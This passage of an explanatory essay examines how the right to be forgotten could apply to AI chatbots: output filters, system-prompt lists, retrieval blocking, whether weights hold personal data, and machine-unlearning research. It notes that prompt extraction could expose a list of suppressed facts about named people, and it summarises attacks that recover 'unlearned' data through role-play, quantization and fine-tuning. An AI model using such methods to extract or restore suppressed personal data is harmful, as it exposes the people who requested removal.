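A filter that uses context is meant to solve these problems. A second language model receives the conversation, the draft answer, a short description of the requester and the fact to suppress, and checks whether the answer attributes that fact to that person. Binns and Edwards describe a related idea in which a model estimates how likely each prompt is to bring up personal data, then warns the user or rephrases the prompt. Such filters cost more to run, and the provider has to keep a description of each requester, which is itself sensitive.

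### One requester among 40 namesakes

Suppose that 40 people are called Ana Ruiz, and that one of them, the woman in the auction notice, has won a request to suppress the auction in answers about her. All the numbers that follow are invented. In one month the chatbot prepares 1,000 answers about the 40 women:

- 30 answers mention the requester's auction, of which 24 contain her full name and 6 refer to her in some other way;
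- 70 answers concern the requester but not the auction, and all contain her name;
- 900 answers concern the other 39 women, and all contain the name. One of the 39 is an auctioneer, and 45 of the answers are about her work.

The provider should block the 30 answers and let the other 970 through. The name filter stops all 994 answers that contain "Ana Ruiz". The name-and-topic filter catches 20 of the 24 named answers about the auction and misses the 4 that use words not on its list. It also stops the 45 answers about the auctioneer. The context filter catches 27 of the 30 and wrongly stops 4 answers about other women who sold a house.

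| Filter | Rightly blocked | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 24 | 6 | 970 | 2.4% |
| Name and topic | 20 | 10 | 45 | 31% |
| Context | 27 | 3 | 4 | 87% |

Nearly all the harm from the name filter falls on people who made no request. Narrowing the filter to a topic removes most of that harm but lets more answers about the auction through. This trade-off is hard to avoid with fixed lists of words, because each extra condition lets through the answers that don't match it.

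The context filter does well here partly because the requester is fairly prominent among her namesakes. It misses 10% of the answers it should stop and wrongly stops about 0.4% of the others. If hardly anyone asked about her and only 3 of the 1,000 answers mentioned her auction, the same error rates would lead the filter to stop about 2.7 answers rightly and 4.1 wrongly, so most of its blocks would be mistakes. An obscure person with a common name is therefore the hardest to protect without harming others, and many of the private individuals who write to Google are probably in this position.

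To catch answers that don't contain her name, the context filter must also check everything the chatbot writes. The provider could save money by running the second model only when the name appears, but then the filter could catch at most 24 of the 30.

If a search engine delists page A for "Ana Ruiz", the other 39 women with that name lose nothing, because the page isn't about them. Delisting also misses pages, since another page with the same story stays in the results until the requester reports it.

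The chatbot can also ask which person the user means. After OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer", Entrepreneur found that ChatGPT said the name could refer to several people and asked for more context. This helps all 40 women, because the chatbot is less likely to mix them up. It protects the requester only to a limited extent, since a user who adds "from Girona" may still be told about the auction.

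### Instructing or training a model to decline

A provider can tell the model what to leave out instead of checking the text with a separate program. It does this in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives along with each user's question. Binns and Edwards credit Zhang and colleagues with suggesting that the system prompt could list people who have made a request and tell the model not to mention them. The user then sees an ordinary polite refusal or an answer that omits something.

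An instruction in the system prompt can be as detailed as one to a human assistant. It might require the model to leave out the 1998 auction when someone asks who Ana Ruiz of Girona is, but to answer questions about the auction itself without naming her. A word filter can't easily do that. But the model may follow the instruction in one conversation and fail to follow it in the next, or apply it to the architect as well. Binns and Edwards think that system prompts could partly solve the problem, but that they are unlikely to be foolproof and may stop the model from giving useful information about people.

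If a system prompt names people and the facts to hide about them, a user who gets the model to reveal its instructions also gets a list of sensitive facts with names attached. The list could also get very long, since the names alone of the half a million people who wrote to Google in the first five years would come to about a million words.

The other way to make a model decline is to fine-tune it on example questions about a person, each paired with a refusal. This changes the weights slightly and teaches the model to refuse, but it may leave the information in place. Binns and Edwards warn that training a model to avoid specific people would seriously harm its usefulness on tasks where users legitimately need information about those people. Trained refusals are also slow to correct. If the requester later runs for parliament, an operator can delete a line from a filter within minutes, but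 reversing a trained refusal may need another round of training and testing.

Training seems better suited to general rules, such as not giving out anyone's home address. Such a rule needs no list of names and protects people who have never filed a request, but it can't implement a decision about a particular conviction.

### Keeping a page out of retrieval

A chatbot that searches the web can use the same kind of list as a search engine, which pairs names with addresses. When the search returns page A and the question is about Ana Ruiz, the provider drops the page before the model reads it. The user gets an answer based on the remaining pages and probably won't notice that one is missing.

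This comes closest to the precision of delisting. The other 39 women keep all their pages, and a mistake is as easy to reverse as in search. However, the provider controls only what the model reads at that moment. Binns and Edwards point out that a model with retrieval can still draw on its training data and can summarise the retrieved pages incorrectly. If the weights contain information about the auction, dropping page A may make the answer worse, because the model could repeat the story without the date or a source the user could check.

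Questions that don't contain her name, such as one about auctions in Girona, can still bring up page A. The provider could therefore check the list again after the model has written its answer. If the answer names Ana Ruiz and draws on a page that is delisted for her, the model rewrites it without the name. This check would change very few answers wrongly, because both the name and the web address must match. It would go further than delisting, though, so the provider would have to decide whether the public needs her name to understand the event.

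#### Whether delisted pages still reach generated answers

A page that Google has delisted can still reach another company's chatbot, because Google's decision binds only Google and the requester has to ask each company separately. It can also reach a chatbot that opens a web address the user supplies.

The answer is less certain for Google's own AI Overviews. As of June 2025, Google explained that it removes delisted pages from results for queries related to a person's name, but it did not mention AI Overviews. Page A can't contribute to an overview if Google writes it only from the results that remain after delisting, but it could come back if the system also runs related searches that leave out the name. No published test seems to settle the matter.

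Google probably cannot legally use a delisted page in an overview for a search on the same name, because repeating the page's content above the results would defeat the purpose of delisting.

### Which countries a block covers

A search company that grants a request must also decide where in the world to hide the link. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius listed this as an open question in 2018. The CJEU answered it on 24 September 2019 in *Google v CNIL*, case C-507/17.

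In 2015 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, ordered Google to apply its delistings to every version of its search engine worldwide. Google delisted links only on its versions for EU countries. It offered to also hide them from anyone searching from the requester's country, whichever version they used. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in 2016. Google challenged the fine, and the French court asked the CJEU how far EU law reaches.

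The CJEU held that EU law does not require worldwide delisting. Many countries have no right to delisting, or they balance privacy and access to information differently, and the judges found no sign that EU lawmakers meant to impose their balance on the rest of the world. Within the EU, a search engine must delist on its versions for all member states. Where necessary, it must also take measures that prevent people in the EU from reaching the link through a search on the name, or at least seriously discourage them. A national authority or court may still order worldwide delisting after weighing the rights involved in a particular case.

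Google now removes a delisted link from all its European search results and uses location signals to restrict access to it from the requester's country. The CJEU referred to searches from any member state, so the location check, as Google describes it, seems somewhat narrower than the judgment. A person in Germany who manages to use a non-European version of Google might still see a link that Google has delisted for a French requester.

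#### Chatbots

A chatbot usually has no separate version for France or Germany, so its provider would have to rely on location signals or the country of the user's account. The provider could then remove mentions of the auction from answers to users in the EU and leave them in answers elsewhere. Travellers and people who disguise their location would sometimes get the wrong version, as they do in search.

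A worldwide block is simpler, and OpenAI seems to have chosen one for its name filter, since American and British journalists got the error for Guido Scorza, an Italian. If that block came from a GDPR request, OpenAI applied it far more widely than *Google v CNIL* requires. A worldwide block may be reasonable for an invented crime, since no country's public gains from reading about it, but it is much harder to defend for a real but old conviction that people elsewhere have a legal right to discuss.

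#### APIs and downloadable models

Location is harder to establish through an API. A developer's server in Texas may send the model a question on behalf of a user in Madrid, and the model's provider sees only the server. The provider could require developers to pass on the user's country, apply every European block to all API traffic, or leave suppression to the developers, who might then need their own copy of the list. Binns and Edwards say it is unresolved under the GDPR whether companies that build on ChatGPT are controllers jointly with OpenAI or separately, and the answer would help determine who has to act on a request. In 2024 OpenAI's name filter did not cover the API, so a developer anywhere, including in the EU, could get answers about all six names.

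The provider of a downloadable model can't enforce any of the measures described here. The model runs on other people's computers, where the provider can't see the questions, the answers or the user's country. The provider can supply a filter or a system prompt with the model, but the person running it can leave them out. The provider also can't apply later requests to copies already downloaded. Refusing to offer the model in the EU would not stop copies from reaching users there. Any protection for a requester therefore has to be in the weights before the provider releases the model.

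## Removing a person from the model's weights

For a downloadable model, changing the weights is the only way to protect Ana Ruiz, but a provider that runs a chatbot on its own servers can filter the answers instead. Lawyers have not settled whether the weights contain her personal data, and the answer partly determines whether European law accepts a filter.

### Whether weights are personal data

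The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models und personenbezogene Daten*, that language models do not contain personal data. Before training, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training then produces numbers that reflect how tokens tend to occur together, and the authority found nothing in those numbers that relates to a particular person. On this view, storing a model isn't processing personal data, and nobody can demand the erasure of data from the model itself. The authority also held that unlawful training does not by itself make it unlawful to use the finished model.

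In Opinion 28/2024, of December 2024, the EDPB declined to give one answer on whether models trained on personal data are anonymous. Such a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about people in the training set from the model itself, and very unlikely that a user could obtain such data through questions, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. A model could therefore count as anonymous while it runs on the provider's servers but lose that status once people can download it, because they can then inspect and retrain it.

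The case for yes comes from Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*. They argue that a model is personal data if someone can extract memorised information about identifiable people by reasonably likely means, and they consider the EDPB's standard for anonymity very hard to meet. They give four replies to Hamburg:

- The GDPR does not care about format. A JPEG file is also just numbers, and it is personal data if it shows a recognisable face.
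- Hamburg's supporters compare a model to a statistical report, but nobody can type a name into a report and get a biography back.
- Data can be personal even if they are blurred or partly wrong.
- In an experiment, GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, completed a sentence about the last name of the US president with "Trump", and the researchers could edit this association.

The first two replies seem strong. The experiment is weaker evidence, because that name appears in a huge number of documents, while Ana Ruiz's may appear in one auction notice. The researchers chose a famous person to avoid exposing anyone, and they say the argument applies to everyone. But Staufer's WikiMem tests found that models had learned fewer facts about lesser-known people, so a model may well hold personal data about a minister and none about Ana Ruiz. There would then be nothing about her to erase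 from the weights, whatever the law says about models in general.

### A right to de-training or a right to a filter

Marco Orofino, a professor of constitutional law in Milan, describes two remedies that could do for AI what delisting did for search. Orofino (2026), in *Chi ha diritto a essere dimenticato?*, calls one of them de-training, which means removing the influence of a person's data from the model. The other is a filter on the model's output. The legal status of the weights affects which of the two a requester can demand:

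| View of the weights | Duty regarding the weights | Duty regarding the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never personal data (Hamburg) | None | Erase or correct on request |
| Depends on the model (EDPB) | Possible de-training, if the model is not anonymous | Erase or correct on request |
| Personal data if extractable (Nolte and colleagues) | De-training in principle, plus access to the data | Erase or correct on request |

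The last view has consequences beyond erasure. Anyone who uploads, downloads or fine-tunes such a model, even a university researcher, would be processing personal data and would need a legal basis. The provider would also have to tell people what the model contains about them. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the provider could question the model systematically, or let people propose their own questions, and then explain that the result is only an approximation. For serious violations, a company can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

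Even so, they accept that some providers may not have to remove particular data from a trained model if they filter its output. In practice, this brings them fairly close to Hamburg's position, at least for a chatbot that runs on the provider's own servers.

Orofino notes that Article 17 doesn't specify whether erasure only stops future processing or also covers what the controller has already derived from the data. He thinks it normally stops only future processing. But if a company had no valid legal basis from the start, erasure has to restore legality and should extend to the derived data too. Relying on legitimate interests, the usual basis for training, requires a three-stage test: the interest must be real and lawful, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's rights must not outweigh it. A company that skipped the test or got it wrong could face a demand for de-training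 years later.

This distinction matters less if the weights do contain personal data. Storage is a form of processing under the GDPR, and it continues as long as the company keeps the model. An order limited to future processing could then still cover the weights.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may settle part of this through the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that includes the proposed rule on legitimate interests for AI. The European Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which might have helped providers argue that weights fall outside it. The member states rejected this change and kept the existing definition in their October 2026 position, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

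They do propose a new rule on pseudonymised data, meaning data that identify a person only in combination with other information. Cornelißen explains that such data would not count as personal for a third party who cannot identify the person. This could matter because Nolte and colleagues regard what a model memorises as a kind of pseudonymised data. A company that downloads a model might claim that it can't tell whose data the model contains. That claim looks weak, since the company could check by prompting the model with a person's name.

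The package's rule on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, is the closest it comes to choosing between de-training and filtering. CED (2026), a document from the Council of European Dentists, reproduces the Commission's proposed wording. A provider must try to keep sensitive data out. If it finds sensitive data in the training data or in the model, it must remove it. If removal takes "disproportionate effort", the provider must instead prevent the data from being used to produce outputs or reaching third parties.

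De-training therefore comes first and filtering is the fallback, but filtering could easily become the normal case. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission's explanation that effort is disproportionate particularly when removing memorised data would require "re-engineering" the model. That describes nearly every request about a large language model. The member states' version seems stricter. In Cornelißen's summary, it lets a company keep the data out of outputs instead of deleting it only if deletion is technically impossible, and retraining a model is possible, though very expensive.

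Both versions assume that a model can contain sensitive personal data, which is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view. Neither would help Ana Ruiz, because a forced sale isn't sensitive data in this sense.

The rule on legitimate interests could affect her more. In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, considered it unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interests in some cases (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, calls this legal basis rather shaky. In its press release *AI* (2026), noyb argues that the new text would make nearly all processing for AI automatically lawful, while Cornelißen reads it as still requiring a weighing of interests. If noyb is right, hardly any training would be unlawful from the start, and Orofino's main ground for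 de-training would almost disappear.

People could still object under Article 21, though noyb points out that they can do so already. At present the right doesn't cover processing based on consent or a contract. The member states would extend it to AI processing on any legal basis, if Cornelißen summarises the text correctly.

### Retraining without the person's data

Retraining from scratch, without the texts about a person, is the standard for exact unlearning, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define it. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the part to forget, *A* the training procedure, and *U* the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if

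*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) has the same distribution as *A*(*D* without *F*).

The definition compares distributions because random factors in training, such as the order of the texts, make two runs on the same data produce different weights. An unlearned model must be one that retraining could equally well have produced, so it is not enough for it to give the same answers as a retrained model to a list of test questions.

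Nolte and colleagues note that the energy for one training run can cost several million dollars. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Bourtoule and colleagues, proposes a cheaper design. The company divides its data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions, so that a removal request affects only one part. But the company has to build the system this way from the beginning, and each model learns from less data.

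A developer that can afford to retrain the model may still fail to find all the texts. Besides page A (the newspaper's auction notice), the training data may contain copies of the notice, a forum discussion, and a local history that refers to "the Ruiz woman". Xu and colleagues warn that a set of texts to forget, if chosen for convenience, can omit some that taught the model the fact. If one copy remains, retraining may teach the model the same fact again.

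### Fine-tuning a model to forget

The usual alternative to retraining is to fine-tune the existing model, making certain text less likely while preserving everything else. In slightly simplified notation, Xu and colleagues write the usual objective, which training makes as small as possible, as

*J*(*θ′*) = *a* · *L*forget(*θ′*) + *b* · *L*retain(*θ′*) + *c* · *Ω*(*θ′*, *θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the original weights and *θ′* for the new ones.

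- *L*forget gets smaller as the model becomes worse at producing the unwanted text.
- *L*retain is the model's average error on text that it should still handle well. It rises if the model forgets other things.
- *Ω* measures how far the new weights have moved from the old ones and discourages large changes. Some methods leave it out.
- The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each term counts.

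In the oldest version, called gradient ascent, *L*forget is the ordinary training error with a minus sign. If the model gives the unwanted text a probability of *p*, the error is −log *p*, so *L*forget is log *p*, which has no lower limit. Training can always reduce *L*forget further by making the text less likely, even if this ruins the model's other abilities.

Suppose a provider wants the model to forget how Ana Ruiz lost her house, and compares three versions of it. The numbers are invented, and *c* is zero:

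| Model | *p* | *L*forget | *L*retain | *J* with *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | *J* with *a* = 1, *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | −0.51 | 2.00 | 1.49 | 19.49 |
| Careful change | 0.02 | −3.91 | 2.05 | −1.86 | 16.59 |
| Drastic change | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 4.00 | −5.21 | 30.79 |

If the text to be forgotten and the text to be retained count equally, the drastic change scores better, even though it doubles the error on all other text. If the text to be retained counts ten times as much, the careful change scores better. The provider has to find a suitable balance by trial and error, and that balance may differ from one request to the next.

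Unlearning should aim to match a model that had never read about Ana Ruiz, rather than push the probability as low as possible. Such a model would still give some ordinary probability, perhaps 2%, to a sentence saying she lost her house. If the unlearned model gives that sentence a probability near zero, anyone comparing her with other people could notice the difference.

Newer methods limit how low the forget term can go. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Ruiqi Zhang, Licong Lin and colleagues (2024) use a loss that flattens out once the text has become much less likely than it was in the original model, so the forget term then has less and less effect on the weights.

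### Editing a single fact

A provider can also try to replace one association and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Editing methods find the layers that contribute most to an answer, then calculate a small change to the weights in those layers that produces a different answer.

Nolte and colleagues used MEMIT, an editing method published in 2022, to change the last name of the US president from "Trump" to "Macron" in GPT-J. The model then completed the original sentence with "Macron", and its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. But when they asked about the president in different words, it still answered "Trump", so the edit had not removed the knowledge from the model.

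This is only one fact in an old model, but a larger test on the same model by Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, supports the same conclusion. They deleted facts with editing methods, then tried to recover them by reading the model's internal calculations and by rephrasing questions. They recovered the supposedly deleted answer 38% of the time.

Editing is better suited to requests to correct a false statement than to requests to suppress a true one. In Schrems's case, an edit could in principle replace the wrong date of birth with the right one. In Ana Ruiz's case, the auction did happen, and the provider has no other true fact to put in its place. If it edited the model to output that she sold her house, it would be introducing a false statement about her.

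### Leaving a person out of future training

OpenAI has offered something less ambitious. *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes how the commission closed a complaint against the company. The commission published the record, dated 9 May 2025, in August 2026.

In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all personal data about them that it had used for training. Dissatisfied with the reply, they complained in October to the Dutch data protection authority, which passed the case to its Irish counterpart the following April. OpenAI eventually supplied a copy of the data it held and more information about training. The complainant was still dissatisfied, and now also objected to OpenAI using their data for training.

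OpenAI answered that its training data are not organised by person and that it has no index, like a search engine's, for finding everything about somebody. It can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this will miss some passages about the person. It had searched for the complainant's verified email address and found nothing. It promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The complainant did not respond, and the Data Protection Commission treated the dispute as settled.

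The promise leaves existing models as they are. It also covers only "verified" data, a term the record doesn't define. If the term means only an email address, a newspaper article that names the person without giving the address would stay in the training data. If it includes the name, the filter might remove articles about other people with the same name. Because the case ended in a settlement, the authority did not decide whether OpenAI's offer satisfied the right to object, let alone the right to erasure.

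One clear advantage of exclusion over unlearning is that nobody has to repair a finished model. Exclusion works best if people can object before training begins. Orofino cites Meta, which announced in 2024 that it would train on its European users' data, suspended the plan after regulators raised concerns, and introduced an online objection form. Meta knows which posts belong to which account, but every company faces OpenAI's difficulty with text that others have written about a person.

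A provider can also limit memorisation for everyone by training with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single text can influence the model much. Xu and colleagues stress that this does not carry out a later request to remove something specific. Differential privacy also gives less protection if the same fact appears in many texts.

### Tests on invented and real people

The first widely used test of unlearning information about people was *TOFU*, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned two small models on all 4,000 pairs. The task was then to make the models forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors were fictional, the models could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. The researchers could also train a second model on the same data minus the authors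 to be forgotten, and compare it statistically with the unlearned one.

None of the four basic methods tested worked well. Gradient ascent, for example, damaged what the model knew about the other authors. These early methods performed poorly when the model had to forget 10% of the authors, but Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues soon reported reasonable results at 50% with their flattened loss.

Real people are harder to remove, since nobody knows which texts the model learned about them from. *RWKU*, by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), uses 200 famous people the models had already learned about, and gives the unlearning methods neither the original texts nor a set of texts to preserve. It tests forgetting with 13,131 questions, more than half of which are attacks, such as asking the model to play a role or adding a misleading introduction. Another 11,379 questions test whether unlearning also damaged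 the model's knowledge of closely related subjects.

After unlearning, models often declined direct questions but revealed the information when asked to fill in a blank or when attacked. Methods that removed more of the targeted information also tended to remove more about related subjects. Removing many people at once was much harder than removing one, and could make a model collapse.

For Ana Ruiz, the neighbours would be the notary Luis Ruiz, the other women who share her name, and the auction. The model uses many of the same weights for all of them. A provider can add text about these neighbours to the retained data, but it has to know they exist, and it may have little text about private people.

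Later tests check more strictly whether a model has forgotten. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) noted that researchers usually check only the model's most likely answer. Chatbots choose among likely words at random, so users also see other answers. When the team drew many answers to the same question, supposedly forgotten information reliably came back with nearly all the unlearning methods they tried. A fact that appears in 2% of answers will still reach some users if enough people ask.

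Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *R-TOFU*, by Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), extends the test with the invented authors to such models. Methods that trained only the final answer left much of the information they were meant to remove in the reasoning. If a provider hides the reasoning, users may not see that information, but it is still in the model.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

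Before running a model, companies often compress it by storing each weight less precisely. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit weight can take only 16. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects unlearning. They tested methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities, with news articles and books as the material to forget. At full precision, the unlearned models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and after compression to 4 bits they retained 83%.

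Compression can undo unlearning because the methods change each weight very little, to protect other knowledge, and rounding can erase a small change. Suppose that unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.53, and that compression rounds to the nearest tenth. Both values become 0.5, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. Larger changes would survive the rounding, but they risk more damage to the model's other knowledge. The test did not concern people, though there seems to be no reason why rounding would affect biographies differently.

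Further training can also restore what a model seemed to have forgotten. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. The facts were independent, so learning some could not teach the model the others, and any others it regained must still have been in the weights. When the facts came from the model's original training, accuracy on the rest returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

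Deeb and Roger also found that tests can overestimate how well removal works if the model learned the facts during fine-tuning. *TOFU* adds its facts this way, so its results are probably better than a provider would achieve for someone the model learned about from the web.

An attacker would rarely go to this trouble for Ana Ruiz, but providers and people who download their models routinely train them further for ordinary reasons. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu et al., 2025) showed that very little fine-tuning can be enough to restore a model's original behaviour.

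Even perfect removal can create a new leak. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), Xiaoyu Wu, Yifei Pang and colleagues studied attackers who have both the old model and one retrained without certain data. The attackers used the differences between the two models to extract removed text more successfully than from the old model alone, in some cases twice as often. Providers of downloadable models can't recall old copies, so each new version could help people work out who was removed.

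These experiments used models far smaller than today's best chatbots. Better methods may follow, but the evidence is still thin. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed research up to late August 2026, conclude that tests on a model do not establish that the information is gone from the documents, stored conversations and other components around the model, or that it will stay gone after updates.

### Why a removed fact can still appear

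In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) make an objection that would hold even if the methods worked perfectly. They distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the output, and argue that neither guarantees the other. A filter leaves the information in the weights, and a model without the original text may still produce the same statement by generalising from what remains or using what a user gives it.

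Take the fact that Ana Ruiz lost her house at auction in 1998, and suppose that the provider has removed every text that says so. The model might still have learned two other things:

1. Ana Ruiz owned the Mill House in Girona at the start of 1998.
2. A court had the Mill House auctioned that year to pay its owner's debts.

The first could come from an interview about old buildings, and the second from a local history that doesn't name her. Neither text states the fact, but a model trained on both can easily infer it. Retraining without the texts that do state it would satisfy the definition of exact unlearning, but the model could still make this inference. The inference could also be wrong. If she sold the house in February, for example, the model would produce a false statement about her.

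To block the inference, the provider must remove one of the two premises. The first is a harmless fact about her, and the second is part of the building's history, which people interested in the building would lose. The provider must remove another fact for each further pair that leads to the same conclusion.

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Ruihan Wu, Chhavi Yadav and colleagues (2024) used invented families to test whether a single fact can be removed so that the model can't deduce it from other facts. If a model knows that Sara is Tom's mother and that Ben is Sara's brother, it can infer that Ben is Tom's uncle, so forgetting that Ben is Tom's uncle requires forgetting one of the other facts too. The four methods they tested on four models either left the fact deducible or removed many unrelated facts along with it.

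As long as page A is online, a chatbot with web search can report the auction without inferring it, whatever the model's weights contain. The provider therefore still needs a list of blocked pages or an output filter.

Orofino replies that the law doesn't require perfect removal. Approximate de-training makes the data much less likely to reappear, and a filter can catch much of what remains. He considers this combination proportionate where full retraining would cost too much or make the model unusable. He compares it to delisting, which was also a compromise.

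The comparison is inexact because Google couldn't delete the newspaper's page, which belonged to somebody else, whereas a provider controls its own weights and could retrain them at some expense. Nolte and colleagues argue that practical difficulty does not cancel a legal duty. Still, Cooper and colleagues' argument strengthens Orofino's position in one respect. If even complete retraining can't guarantee that the chatbot won't mention the auction, it is hard to justify demanding it for Ana Ruiz alone when a filter would protect her better.

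That reasoning doesn't extend to downloadable models, where the filter is optional and approximate removal has to work alone. It also sets no limit on how much information may remain. Xu and colleagues would require a provider to set limits, before testing, on the information left behind, the loss of useful abilities and changes to unrelated answers. The provider would have to meet those limits under every kind of access and attack that it claims to cover. Orofino also wants verifiable standards for the remaining risk. A requester might reasonably accept a 1% chance that a chatbot mentions an old auction, but not the same chance that it gives her address to a stalker.

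## Who decides, and who can overrule the decision

An employee of the search engine or chatbot company makes the first and usually final decision on a request. A person whose request is refused can go to a data protection authority or a court, and a question from their case may eventually reach the CJEU. The newspaper whose article disappears from the results has no comparable route, and neither do the people who would have read it.

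### One refused request on its way up

A man in Italy whose criminal proceedings ended in a dismissal asked Google to delist news about him. Google agreed only in part, according to MediaLaws' *The Italian Supreme Court reaffirms the non derogable balancing*. A reform of Italian criminal procedure then allowed people in his position to have a note supporting delisting added to the court's decision. He obtained the note and asked again, but Google refused because of the public's interest in the information.

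At this stage, the reviewer reads the requester's explanation and the pages concerned, but does not normally ask the newspapers for their view.

The man complained to the Italian data protection authority, which charges no fee. Google then has to explain its refusal, and the authority can order it to delist. He could instead have sued Google directly, as the two investment managers in *TU and RE* did. The authority rejected the complaint, and so did the Court of Naples. Hogan Lovells, the law firm that represented Google, describes what appears to be the same case in Italy's Supreme Court. The judges confirmed that Google's partial removal was lawful. They thought that keeping pages updated with the favourable outcome both informed readers and protected the man.

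In other cases, the bodies that can overrule a search engine have disagreed with each other. In 2017 the Italian authority ordered a search engine to delist certain URLs on its non-European versions too. The Court of Milan reversed the order, but in November 2022 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, confirmed that such orders are legitimate (Apa and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Court of Cassation allows global delisting/removal orders against search engines*). Courts also catch plain mistakes, though slowly. The law firm Canella Camaiora describes a man whose criminal case had become time-barred. An administrative oversight at Google left some of the links he had complained about up for more than a year, and in 2024 the Court of Rome held that this had infringed his right to be forgotten.

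A national judge who is unsure what EU law means sends the CJEU a question, and decides the case after receiving the answer. Nobody can appeal to the CJEU. The process takes years. Costeja González complained to the Spanish authority in March 2010, and the CJEU answered in May 2014. The two investment managers sued in Cologne in 2015, and the German Federal Court of Justice gave its final judgment in May 2023. It let the articles stay in the results but ordered Google to drop the thumbnails.

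| Stage | Who takes part | Who is usually absent |
|---|---|---|
| Company reviewer | Requester | Publisher, readers |
| Data protection authority | Requester, company | Publisher, readers |
| National court | Requester, company, and the authority if its decision is in dispute | Publisher, readers |
| CJEU | The parties, EU governments, European Commission | Publisher and readers, unless they joined the national case |

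Advocacy groups have occasionally spoken for readers in delisting cases. In *Google v CNIL*, the Wikimedia Foundation, the free-speech organisation Article 19 and several press freedom groups joined the French proceedings, which allowed them to argue before the CJEU as well. That case was famous and concerned the law's worldwide reach. Such groups are unlikely to join a dispute over two local news items.

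Courts can weigh a publisher's interests even when the publisher takes no part in the case. In 2019 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that judges must consider a broadcaster's freedom of expression in a dispute between Google and a woman who wanted a programme transcript delisted. But if the broadcaster is absent, Google has to argue on its behalf, and Google may not care much about one transcript.

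A requester can appeal a refusal, but when Google wrongly delists an article, the requester has no reason to complain and the people this harms rarely find out. Google delisted nearly half of the URLs in its five-year study, and outsiders were unlikely to review those decisions.

### Whether a company should judge the public interest

Critics objected to this arrangement from the start. In July 2014 a committee of the British House of Lords said it was wrong in principle to leave search engines to decide thousands of individual cases by vague criteria. A company has no mandate to determine what the public should be able to find, and it decides in private. It also has an incentive to remove too much, because a regulator can fine it for wrongly keeping a link but cannot punish it for wrongly hiding one. Google's refusal rate suggests that this pressure is not overwhelming, at least for a company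 that can afford lawyers. A smaller chatbot provider might well give in more often.

Google tried to answer the criticism in 2014 by convening an advisory council of eight outside members, including Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and former German justice minister Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger. They held public hearings in seven European cities and published their report in February 2015. The head of the French data protection authority had dismissed the exercise before it began, noting that Google picked the members and controlled the meetings.

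The council recommended criteria, largely similar to those of the regulators, and some changes to procedure, but it decided no cases. It said that Google should notify publishers of delistings as far as the law allows, and that publishers should be able to challenge a delisting before a data protection authority or a similar public body. The GDPR, which came later, gives them no such appeal. Wales dissented, opposing the whole legal situation because it forced a company to judge fundamental rights while publishers had no proper way to appeal.

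A rough calculation suggests that regulators could handle the volume of delisting requests, though at considerable expense. Defenders of the system say they could not. At the 2026 pace, Google will receive about 311,000 requests in a year. If each official decided eight requests a day and worked 220 days a year, the job would take about 177 officials. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, puts the entire staff of Ireland's data protection authority at 175. Europe could pay for a second authority of that size, but it would be harder to find people who know the language, courts and local politics of every country. The estimate also leaves out managers, appeals and every search engine other than Google.

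Another reply, a legal one, is that the GDPR leaves the first decision on an erasure request to the controller in every industry, so a bank or an online shop also has to judge its own case. Controllers often find this hard. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) draws on replies from 764 organisations that 32 authorities questioned about how they handle erasure. The authorities rated compliance as "average". Some organisations misused the exceptions or struggled to weigh erasure against other rights, and some had no written procedure. Google's reviewers are probably better at this than most because they do it all day. But an online shop seldom has to decide what the public may find out about a politician, so the comparison explains why Google makes the first decision without fully justifying that arrangement.

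### Telling the publisher

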